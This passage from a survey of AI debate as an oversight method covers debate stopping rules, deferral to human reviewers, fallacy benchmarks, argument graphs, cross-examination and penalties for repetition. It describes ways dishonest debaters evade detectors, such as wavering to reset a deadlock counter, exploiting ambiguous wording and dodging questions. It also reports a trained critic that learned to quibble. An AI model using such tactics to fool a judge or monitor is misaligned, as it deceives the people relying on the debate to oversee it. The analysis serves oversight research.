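Even so, the rule did fairly well on MMLU-Pro with seven agents. It scored 47.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 53.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the other stopping rules in the comparison. A single Qwen model scored 51.4%. On multiple-choice questions, the rule also generally used fewer tokens than stopping at the first majority. On questions about legal contracts, debate did worse than a single model even with this rule. One GPT-5-mini scored 83.4%, while three of them debating scored at most 80.6% under any of the rules that Bilgin and colleagues compared without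 a judge.

### When to hand the question to a person

These rules end a debate when the agents agree or when further debate looks pointless, but the answer may still be wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, estimate more directly how likely the answer is to be right. After each round, their system finds the k past debates most similar to the current one at the same stage and calculates how often the leading answer was right. It then subtracts one margin because those debates differ from the current one, and another because there are only k of them. If the result is above a set threshold, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and if the result is still too low after the last round, a person decides.

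Suppose the threshold is 0.85, the leading answer was right in 95% of similar debates, and the allowance for imperfect resemblance is 0.01. With the researchers' settings, the allowance for sample size is 0.08 for 512 similar debates and 0.15 for 128. With 512 debates, the system would act, because 0.95 − 0.01 − 0.08 = 0.86, which is above the threshold. With 128, the result would be only 0.79, so the system would carry on.

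In tests on six sets of questions, with at most four rounds, the system handled up to 84% of a set without a person, and up to 96% of the answers it acted on were right. On the sets where it was least reliable, it referred most questions to people. By default, the system judges whether debates are similar using only two numbers: the average probability that the agents give to the leading answer, and its margin over the next. Two debates with the same numbers therefore count as similar even if the arguments in one are circular.

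### The patch dispute under these rules

Suppose B maintains throughout that the patch is unsafe. The table shows A's original, circular defence beside a sound one, and the last column gives HCP-MAD's deadlock counter.

| Round | Circular defence | Sound defence | Answers of A and B | Deadlock counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The patch is safe | The patch is safe | safe, unsafe | 0 |
| 1 | It passes its tests | It passes its tests | safe, unsafe | 1 |
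| 2 | The tests' authors are careful | An outside laboratory checked the tests | safe, unsafe | **2: stop** |
| 3 | They write safe patches like this one | The laboratory's report lists every fault it looked for | safe, unsafe | not reached |

The counter correctly detects that neither side is changing its position. But it gives the same reading for both defences, because it records only the word "safe" from A. It also stops the debate before A completes the circle, so the manager never reads the claim that would show A's argument is circular.

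The other rules also fail to distinguish a circular defence by A from a sound one. When two agents take opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, stance entropy stays at 1, above the 0.24 threshold, so the debate runs until the turn limit. If the judge in Morandi's method scored the agreement at 0.30 each time, that method would stop after two rounds and report no consensus.

This matters less in a multi-agent debate, where a deadlock only leads to a vote. Debaters before a judge defend opposite answers, so a deadlock is to be expected even if both argue well. The counter is also easy to evade. If A says in round 2 that it is no longer sure and returns to "safe" in round 3, the counter resets to zero. A debater can therefore prolong the debate by deliberately wavering, but will set off the detector by steadily holding a sound position.

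## Can language models recognise circular reasoning?

The deadlock counter and similar stopping rules miss A's circular argument because they record only answers or scores. A language model can read the arguments, so a designer could ask one whether A is arguing in a circle. Most research on this question tests whether models can name the fallacy in a passage when asked. A judge would also have to avoid being persuaded by a circular argument when nobody has mentioned fallacies, and to tell a circle that begs the question from a harmless one.

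### Naming the fallacy

*Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tested six models on LOGIC, a set of 2,449 fallacious passages from quiz sites and other teaching material. A model reads a passage and chooses one of 13 labels. Given only the list of labels, the models chose correctly for 56% to 63% of the test passages. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) had reported 40% for GPT-4, an older model.

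Papadopulos and colleagues then gave the models descriptions of each fallacy's usual form. One model explained what was wrong with each training passage, and another, o4-mini, turned the passages and explanations into roughly three to six patterns per fallacy. With these patterns and some similar solved examples, o4-mini reached 74.2%. When the models had to match a passage to a pattern before labelling it, all six were more accurate on circular reasoning than on any other fallacy. Equivocation, which means using a word in two senses within one argument, was much harder, and GPT-4.1-mini missed every case. Papadopulos and colleagues attribute such differences to structure, since circular arguments have a recognisable logical form that equivocations often lack.

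The circular passages may also be familiar to the models. One argues for the truth of the Bible from God's existence, and for God's existence from the Bible. This is close to the example in Howard Kahane's 1969 textbook, so a model could label it correctly from memory. Jeong and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on labelled examples from LOGIC. It reached 80%, which suggests that a program can do well on these passages by learning their typical wording.

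For *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for less familiar material on a Reddit forum of joke science questions. They labelled 502 posts with 14 kinds of fallacy and rewrote the questions as arguments. "Why do meteors always land in craters?" became an argument that craters cause meteors. Because few posts begged the question, they also generated 20 examples that did, using a rule written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rule requires a claim and an argument for it whose meaning relies on the claim.

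Eight of the nine models recognised at least 95% of the artificial examples as begging the question, and the ninth, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, recognised 75%. On the Reddit posts, scores ranged from 43% for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-2 to 86% for GPT-4o. Circular arguments written to a formula may be easier to spot than ones people write naturally. But every Reddit score is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven posts, and a single post would change a model's score by 14 percentage points.

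These scores also don't account for false alarms. Xu and colleagues let a model list several fallacies for one passage and counted a fallacy as recognised if it appeared anywhere in the list. When they mixed in 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages, all nine models missed very few fallacies but wrongly found fallacies in many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged advice that beginners start on a flat board as too general. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to raise more false alarms than the others. A judge that relied on such a model would get false reports of fallacies by honest debaters.

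Accuracy falls further when there are more labels to choose from. *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 232 kinds of fallacy, with one example of each. Given a description of every fallacy, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 42% to 44% of the time. The researchers then broke each description into yes-or-no questions and listed which fallacies the models often confused. With both aids, accuracy rose to 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.2% for Gemini and 47.8% for GPT-4o. These gains are probably overstated, because the list of confusions came from the models' earlier mistakes on the same 232 examples.

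The models' typical mistakes also differed. When Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong, it most often chose hasty generalisation, followed by the complex question fallacy, while GPT-4o most often chose personal attack and Gemini chose appeal to emotion. A complex question presupposes something unproved, such as "Have you stopped cheating?", so it is closely related to begging the question. LOGIC puts such questions in a class called "intentional fallacy", although one of the patterns that o4-mini wrote for that class describes them as assuming what is to be proven. A model may therefore recognise that an argument assumes its conclusion and still be marked wrong, because the benchmark classifies that fault under another name.

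Most of these test passages are a sentence or two long, so the whole circle appears in one place. In the patch dispute, A's first and fourth claims are several turns apart and worded differently, so a high score on LOGIC is little evidence that a model would connect them.

Papadopulos and colleagues tested o4-mini on excerpts from televised US presidential debates, but the six fallacy labels for those excerpts don't include circular reasoning. None of these four studies tests models on whole debate transcripts, and the newest models in them, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. Models released since then probably label short passages better, but these benchmarks don't measure whether they can also trace a circular argument through a long debate.

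### Resisting a circular argument

A model that can name a fallacy on request may still be persuaded by it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measured this with LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers. Each test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, the test ends, because the model has no correct belief to lose.
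2. The model reads a false claim about the answer, with no argument. If it accepts the claim, the test ends.
3. The model reads up to three arguments for the false claim, all using the same kind of fallacy, and answers the question again after each one. The test ends if it switches to the wrong answer.

The score, LFR@3 (logical fallacy resistance after three attacks), is

(questions on which the model has not given the wrong answer after three arguments) / (questions that reached step 3).

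If 400 questions reach step 3 and the model holds out on 360 of them, it scores 90%. Saying it is unsure counts as holding out.

The table gives average scores over LoFa's four sets of questions.

| Model | Circular reasoning | Equivocation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 93% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 87% |

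All six models resisted circular reasoning better than equivocation. Among the Llama models, the larger ones resisted circular arguments better, but size made little difference with equivocation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are better evidence of this pattern than of how current models would perform.

The circular arguments in LoFa may be unusually easy to resist. In one test, the question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust, and the correct answer is oxygen. The sample arguments are that silicon is abundant because studies show it, and that studies show it because silicon is abundant. They also draw attention to the circle, which a debater who wanted to win would hide. The last one ends with "Circular? Yes—but that's what makes it irrefutable."

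The equivocation for the same question is subtler. It redefines "abundant" to mean existing on its own, then objects that the oxygen in rocks is bound up with other elements. To catch this, the listener has to notice that the word's meaning has changed. Catching a disguised circle also requires tracking meaning, because the circle repeats the same claim in different words. The low equivocation scores are therefore some reason to doubt that models would resist a well-disguised circle as often as they resist LoFa's open ones.

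It is also unclear why models sometimes change their answers. On Hahn and Oaksford's account, a purely circular argument provides no evidence, so a model that has rejected the bare claim has no good reason to change its answer. But the model sees the bare claim once and the fallacious arguments up to three times, so it may be responding to persistence. It may also be responding to a confident tone. Repeating the bare claim three times would show how much of the effect comes from repetition alone. The arguments could also include invented facts, such as a false percentage of silicon in the crust, which could persuade a model whatever the form of the argument.

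For debate, LoFa's biggest limitation is that its first step removes every question the model can't answer. It therefore measures how well a model keeps to an answer it already knows, whereas a debate judge often starts without one and may be easier to mislead. Counting "unsure" as resistance also inflates the scores, because a judge that moves from the right answer to uncertainty has been partly misled.

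Reasoning step by step seems to help. When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason before answering one of the four sets of questions, its scores rose by 7 to 13 points for most kinds of fallacy, but its resistance to appeals to authority fell by about 2 points.

An earlier test called LOGICOM was closer to a debate, with one model trying to persuade another while a third moderated. Shen and colleagues report that fallacious arguments often changed the second model's position. They object that LOGICOM used topics with no agreed answer, such as whether the school day should be longer, so a change of position isn't necessarily a mistake.

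### Telling harmful circles from harmless ones

A judge that objected to every circle would also reject harmless ones, such as two independent witnesses whose accounts support each other. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied a related mistake, in which a model says that a set of statements is contradictory when the statements only refer to one another in a circle. One of Bae's examples, retold here with names, has three speakers:

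- Ana says that Ben's statement is true.
- Ben says that Cleo's statement is false.
- Cleo says that Ana's statement is false and Ben's is true.

Ana's statement is true exactly when Ben's is. Cleo says that one is false and the other true, which is impossible, so Cleo's statement is false. Ben's statement is therefore true, and so is Ana's. This is the only consistent answer, but nobody can find it by checking one statement at a time, because each depends on another that is still undecided.

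Some circles are contradictory, as when three inspectors each say that the next one's report is false. A model that calls every circle a contradiction would get this case right, but it would be wrong about Ana, Ben and Cleo.

Bae built 56 circular sets of four to six statements, each with exactly one consistent solution. Four models had to say whether a particular statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole set was inconsistent. "Inconsistent" was always wrong. For comparison, Bae removed the circle from each set by replacing some references to other statements with their correct truth values, which kept the solution the same. Cleo's statement, for example, could become "false and true", which is false. Ben's statement is then true, and so is Ana's.

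The table shows approximately how often each model wrongly answered "inconsistent".

| Model | Circular sets | Same solution, no circle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% | 1% |

Circular reasoning raised the rate at which models reported contradictions by an average of 31.0 percentage points (confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). The difference was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B, which often reported contradictions even when the reasoning was not circular.

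The effect was about the same when the statements described switches that were on or off, so the word "true" did not cause it. Bae also rewrote each set as a list of logical conditions that didn't mention truth. The models found these lists harder, with 18% of answers correct compared with 32% for the circular sets, but they answered "inconsistent" 36.4 percentage points less often, so difficulty doesn't explain the effect either. Their most common mistake on these lists was to say that the answer was undetermined.

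Models might also react badly to unfamiliar text. To test this, Bae compared the circular sets with non-circular versions that were about equally predictable to each model, and found a gap of 37.1 points. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because in 159 of the 171 comparisons the matched version was the non-circular one Bae had already used. But the circular wording was more predictable to all four models than that non-circular version, which also counts against this explanation.

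A smaller test used self-referring sentences in ordinary language. Models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often when a sentence's truth couldn't be settled by following its references than when it could. Self-reference alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the mistake. Bae concludes that models take it as a sign of contradiction when they can't settle a truth value step by step.

This habit can look like skill if a test contains only real paradoxes. The models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular sets that were contradictory, but also for 43% of those that were not. Rewriting the circular sets as conditions reduced false reports of contradiction, but correct reports also fell, from 64% to 16%. Bae suggests giving the conditions to a separate logic program instead, which would work only if someone could translate the statements correctly.

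The four models are fairly small and openly available, and Bae notes that models trained to reason on such puzzles may behave differently. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, rarely made the mistake. The puzzles are also about which statements are true, while a circular argument is about which statements support which, so the results show that some models confuse a circle with a contradiction, but not how often a model would mistake harmless mutual support for begging the question.

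That mistake would matter in a debate. If two laboratories had each tested the patch and also vouched for each other's methods, a judge that rejected both reports as circular would discard good evidence.

A direct test could give a model the same transcript twice, changing only whether the manager knows about the authors' forty trouble-free patches. A's argument from the authors' care begs the question only if the manager doesn't know about them, so a model that flagged it both times would be reacting to the form of the argument. LoFa and the fallacy benchmarks include no such pairs and give each passage a single label regardless of what the reader knows.

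## What is lost when a debate is turned into a graph of arguments?

A language model that reads a debate has to work out what each side is arguing and whether the argument is circular. A designer could instead have the model only turn the transcript into a graph, with a dot for each claim and an arrow from each reason to the claim it supports, and have an ordinary program search the graph for cycles.

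To find a circle, the program starts at any claim, follows the arrows and keeps a list of the claims on its current path. If it reaches a claim already on the list, it has found a circle. If it runs out of arrows, it goes back to the last fork and tries another route. It never has to follow the same arrow twice, so searching even a graph with thousands of claims takes a fraction of a second.

Proof checkers also rule out circular arguments automatically. In the proof language Lean, a proof is a kind of program. According to Lean's reference manual, letting programs call themselves freely would allow circular proofs, in which a proposition P is true because P is true. Lean therefore requires a justification for every definition that refers to itself, usually that something gets smaller each time. A function that counts down from n can call itself on n − 1, because it must eventually reach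 0. A proof of P that appeals to P unchanged makes nothing smaller, so Lean rejects it. The check also rejects some definitions that do terminate, such as a second countdown function in the manual, which Lean accepts only after the programmer rewrites its test for zero.

Mathematicians can draw the graph before the proof is finished. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, which maps every formalized statement and how the statements depend on one another. Volunteers with a few free hours could pick one statement and prove it, because each statement has a single exact wording.

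Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant, and its manual says that a successful check is meaningful only if it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that 290 of the theorems in the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. The headline result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Such mismatches are likely to be more common when translating a debate about a patch than when translating mathematics.

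### Drawing the patch dispute

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the text of a debate into a graph. The extraction consists of four tasks: cutting the text into pieces, labelling each piece as a claim or a premise, finding which pieces are related, and labelling each relation as attack or support. None of these tasks involves deciding whether two pieces make the same claim or adding premises that nobody stated, and both are necessary for the patch dispute.

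Cutting the text into claims already causes trouble. A's last statement is that the authors write safe patches like this one. The phrase "like this one" implies that this patch is safe, which is the circular part, but no run of consecutive words in the sentence states that claim. A program that only cuts text will keep the sentence whole, and must then count it as either the same as claim 1 or different from it, although it is partly the same and partly different.

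A also never explains why writing safe patches shows that someone is careful, so somebody has to supply that premise. "Like this one" could mean "including this one" or "of the same kind as this one". On the second reading, A is appealing to other patches, and the missing premise is that those patches turned out to be safe. A charitable reader who adds this premise repairs A's argument with evidence that A never offered.

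Deciding where to draw the arrows also takes judgement. Claim 3, that the tests' authors are careful, supports the step from claim 2 to claim 1, and a graph with arrows only between claims can't show this. The closest option is an arrow from claim 3 to claim 1, but it wouldn't show that claim 3 gives claim 1 no support without claim 2.

B's three questions don't appear in the graph, because a question is neither an attack nor a support. This does no harm as long as A answers each one. But if B asks whether the tests cover two people saving the same file at once, and A changes the subject, the graph will look as if B had never asked. A program searching the graph could therefore not detect that A evaded the question, even though it could find a circular argument.

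Finding circles depends most on deciding which claims are the same. The table compares A's circular defence with a sound one that cites the authors' record. An arrow means "supports", and the links omit claim 2 for brevity.

| A's ground for claim 3 | Program's decision | Links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They write safe patches like this one | same as claim 1 | 1 → 3 → 1 | finds the real circle |
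| They write safe patches like this one | new claim | 4 → 3 → 1 | misses the real circle |
| They wrote forty safe patches before this one | new claim | 5 → 3 → 1 | correctly finds no circle |
| They wrote forty safe patches before this one | same as claim 1 | 1 → 3 → 1 | invents a circle |

A circular argument made in the debate and one created by the conversion to a graph produce identical graphs, so someone has to check the transcript to tell them apart.

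Merging two different claims creates a circle whenever one already supports the other, directly or through other claims. In a line of twelve claims, each supporting the next, this is true of all 66 pairs. If a program wrongly merged 1% of such pairs, with independent errors, it would report a false circle in about 48% of sound arguments of this length. A designer can make the program merge less readily, but it will then miss more paraphrases.

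When the program fails to recognize a paraphrase, repeating an argument also gives it more weight. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions has an initial strength of 0.7. An argument of strength 0.8 supports it, and the objection that the tax raises costs, with strength 0.6, attacks it. Under the quadratic energy formula, the claim ends at 0.71. If the objectors restate their point and the program records it as a new argument, the claim falls to 0.60. A third version of the same point lowers it to 0.35.

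### How accurately do models recover the links?

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer a graph from a debate. The test used 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. People had already divided each debate into arguments and recorded which arguments attacked or supported others. The models saw only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order and had to rank them by strength.

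The researchers compared these rankings with those that a method called QuAD calculated from the graph, with every argument starting at 0.5. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In some conditions the models also listed the attacks and supports. A link counted as correct only if both arguments and the type of relation were right. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result, combines the share of reported links that were correct with the share of real links that the models found.

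The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

| Prompt | Ranking, DebatePedia | Ranking, *Twelve Angry Men* | Links (F1), DebatePedia | Links (F1), *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | – |
| One example | 0.26 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
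| Step-by-step, one example | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step-by-step, three examples | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

With a plain instruction, the rankings were almost unrelated to the graph. Worked examples that explicitly stated the links helped a lot, but less in long debates.

| Act of *Twelve Angry Men* | Arguments | Ranking, plain instruction | Ranking, step-by-step with three examples | Links (F1), step-by-step with three examples |
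|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

To find a circle, a program needs every link in it. Given three worked examples, the models found 73% of the real links in the shortest act and 53% in the longest. If misses were independent, the models would find all three links of a three-step circle about 39% of the time at the higher rate and 15% at the lower. Even in the shortest act, about a third of the links they reported were wrong, and a wrong link can complete a circle that nobody argued.

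The models also relied on the order in which the arguments were made. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's correlation using the best overall prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. A debater who returns to an old point after a digression disrupts the order in much the same way.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, although DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, did worse on DebatePedia than all four. A low correlation doesn't always mean the model is wrong, because QuAD gave every argument the same starting strength, while a model may give less weight to factually weak ones.

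However, the study provides little evidence about circular exchanges. QuAD is guaranteed to give an answer only for graphs without cycles, so Sanayei and colleagues used only such graphs. People had also separated the arguments before the models received them, so the models never had to divide a transcript into arguments or decide whether two passages made the same claim.

### Using graphs to decide debates

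Han and colleagues used graphs to predict who won a debate. Their 2,186 yes-or-no questions came from six collections, including Supreme Court arguments, Oxford-style debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. For each speaker, a model writes one argument for or against the proposed outcome. It can then add a second level, with one supporting and one attacking argument for each speaker. A formula combines the strengths of the arguments.

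| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the debate | 74.4% |
| A decision model, which outputs probabilities, reads the debate | 77.0% |
| Graph, with the decision model's probability as its starting point | 78.4% |
| The same graph, starting from 50% | 74.8% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier graph method, at the same depth | 64.6% |

The best graph method beat the decision model by 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 questions. Without the decision model's reading of the whole debate, the graph method was barely more accurate than the language model reading the debate directly. The graph seems to add something to a direct reading, but is a poor replacement for one. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

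These graphs leave out most of the transcript. With two speakers and two levels, a graph has seven arguments, however long the debate was. In the patch dispute, A's four claims might become a single argument that the patch is safe because it passes tests by careful authors. The model may also add reasons that neither speaker gave. Every argument points to exactly one argument at the level above, so the graph can't contain a circle even if the debate did. This matters little for predicting an audience's vote, but it makes the method unsuitable for detecting circular arguments.

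### When the same words change meaning

The debates OpenAI ran between people in 2019 show what a graph would have to capture. When debaters wrote freely, the dishonest ones repeated variants of their best point and pretended not to understand questions. Barnes and colleagues tried to prevent this with stricter formats, in which debaters stated short claims and then focused on one of them, but debaters then exploited ambiguity instead.

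One physics debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and air together, the displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement increases, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. So the dishonest debater could mean the ice alone when questioned about the increase, and the ice and air together when questioned about the overflow.

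This argument uses the same wording for two different claims, the reverse of a paraphrase. An accurate graph needs a separate dot for each meaning, and would then show that neither meaning connects the escaping air to the overflow. A program that identifies claims by their wording will draw one dot and an unbroken line of support.

The judge can't simply penalise vague statements, because honest debaters make them too. Each side had 250 characters per round for its argument, and even an ordinary phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings.

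Some dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims, so anyone checking the claims one at a time would find nothing wrong. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 follow-up, describes a remedy that adds a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. An honest debater can then dispute the overall impression instead of having to pick one claim to challenge.

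### Cross-examining a copy

The team used cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and show the judge the answer. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't choose a meaning that has since become convenient.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater challenges the step to the overflow. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater challenges the claim that the displacement increases. The rules allow about ten attempts at a question, and the questioner chooses which answer to show. A copy that gave a damaging answer 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of giving one at least once in ten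 independent attempts.

Cross-examination would help B in the patch dispute. B could ask a copy of A, saved just after claim 4, whether "safe patches like this one" includes this patch. If A says yes, the argument is clearly circular. If A says no, A is relying on other patches, and B can ask which ones. But cross-examination exposes debaters who change position, and a circular argument can be consistent. If A stands by all four claims, its answers will stay the same, so B still has to notice the circle and ask the question that exposes it.

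Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested a substitute procedure for them, which they had not tested. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed meaning, that debater's partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question as the debater. The challenger's partner then guesses which answer came from the debater's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make the challenge, whether or not anyone has changed meaning.

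Paraphrase also came up again in the comments. If one copy answers "dog" and another "canine", someone has to decide whether the answers differ, and that may depend on the question. Yes-or-no questions avoid this, but a debater's copies could all agree to say yes. Another comment suggested reversing some questions at random, so that "yes" would not always mean the same thing.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that a copy could evade a question by calling it badly framed. The honest debater can show the judge that reply, and a debater who wouldn't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to rely on it later, but the team thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work. Cross-examination might also give a losing debater new ways to cause confusion and force a draw, and it doesn't help when an argument is so long that neither debater can find the flaw.

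Training might be unstable too. Since both debaters are copies of the same system, each would have to be unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot confer in secret and lose unless they make the same move. They thought the game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a strategy.

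More recent training offers limited evidence on ambiguity. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, in which words are less likely to shift in meaning than in an argument about whether test authors are careful.

### Arguments that nobody has made yet

Even a perfect graph covers only what people have said so far. In the holiday debate, Bob wins because nobody answers his point that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Suppose Alice now says that the passport office has suspended its expedited service. This defeats Bob's reply, so her original objection stands again and Bob loses, which reverses the verdict on all three earlier arguments.

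Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* argues that this is normal in real disputes. Suppose someone says that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone agrees, they can't draw a conclusion about the lockdowns until they also know how large the harm was, what benefits the lockdowns had and how to weigh the two. Someone else can then object that lockdowns violate civil rights whatever their harms and benefits. People who have to give up a false claim usually keep arguing on other grounds. This is a strong objection to any map meant to settle a whole dispute, but a weaker one to searching for circular arguments, which requires only the links within one line of argument.

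New arguments also undermine the proofs that argument games must end, because those proofs assume a fixed list of n arguments. A debater using ordinary language can write another argument after using every one on the list, so n grows as the debate goes on.

A length limit makes the list of possible statements finite again, so a ban on repeating the exact text guarantees that the debate will eventually end. But with 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10³⁶⁹ possible statements of 250 characters. Although most are gibberish, there are enough sensible ones to keep a debate going for longer than any judge's lifetime.

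Merging similar arguments shortens the list, but the program must decide how similar two arguments must be to count as one. B has objected that nobody tested the patch on old computers, in a leap year or with translated menus. If the program treats these as versions of one objection, that nobody tested every condition, B may raise it once and the dispute soon ends. But if the patch really does fail in leap years, B can no longer report it. If the program treats each condition as a separate objection, B can keep raising new ones.

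## What happens if judges or rewards penalise repetition and delay?

Once a debater loses reward for repeating itself, it matters more whether two objections count as the same. A designer who wants to discourage both A's circular defence of the patch and B's endless objections has at least four ways to do it.

| Design | What it observes | Who pays | How to satisfy it without arguing better |
|---|---|---|---|
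| The judge's instructions say to discount repetition | The debate as the judge understands it | A debater whom the judge finds repetitive, through lost votes | Reword the old point |
| A referee rejects illegal moves | Each move and the record of earlier ones | The speaker, who loses the move | Say something new but irrelevant |
| A program fines circles in an argument graph | The claims and links it extracts | The side whose claims form the circle | Leave the last link unstated |
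| Each turn or word has a price | Only the amount of speech | Whoever speaks | Make short objections that need long answers |

### Telling the judge to discount repetition

An instruction to penalise repetition takes only one sentence in the judge's prompt. But if claim 4 restates claim 1, the judge has to notice that before it can discount claim 4.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, used a similar instruction but gave it to the debaters. Two models debated whether another model's answer contained an error, and a judge decided. In competitive debates each tried to win, and in consensus-seeking ones they revised their answers toward agreement. In the researchers' own collaborative version, debaters defended opposite answers while looking for the truth and accepting each other's good points. The researchers told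 these debaters that the judge would value "novel, non-redundant contributions" and that there would be "penalties for repetition or unsupported claims".

The table gives F2 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs. F2 gives more weight to finding real errors than to avoiding false reports.

| Debaters (the first is also the judge) | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative | Better debater alone |
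|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate did far better than competitive debate, but the warning that repetition would be penalised may not have contributed. The debaters also had a different goal, and the collaborative version skipped the debate whenever the two models agreed at the start. The judge's printed prompt doesn't mention repetition, and no debater was actually penalised for repeating itself.

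Chen and colleagues never tested the warning separately. When they removed the system for checking quotations, the average score for one pair of models changed from 86.20 to 86.15. The warning is in the same block of the prompt, so this run may have removed it too, in which case the warning made almost no difference to the score. Collaborative debates were less redundant than consensus-seeking ones, in which models often copied each other's arguments almost word for word, but copying a partner is a different fault from repeating oneself to a judge.

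Training may override an instruction to the debaters. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained ended up quibbling both when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and when its prompt told it to argue against every solution, because the reward was the same in both cases. An instruction to the judge avoids this problem as long as the judge isn't trained.

There is still little evidence that repetition sways model judges. Bouleimen and colleagues tested the illusory truth effect and found that results differed between models. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, arguing at greater length moved people's verdicts by 11.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 22.3. The longer side also received an extra supporting reason, so this doesn't test repetition alone. A direct test would show a judge the same debate with and without the repeated points.

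### Can judges make use of a debate?

A judge who learns nothing from a debate is unlikely to be good at deciding which parts of it to ignore. Carro and colleagues compared people with AI judges on 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again after it. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the technology. The percentages for the basic debate condition imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after it.

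| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

When a single AI system argued for one answer, people's accuracy did not improve: it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The opposing argument therefore seems to have mattered.

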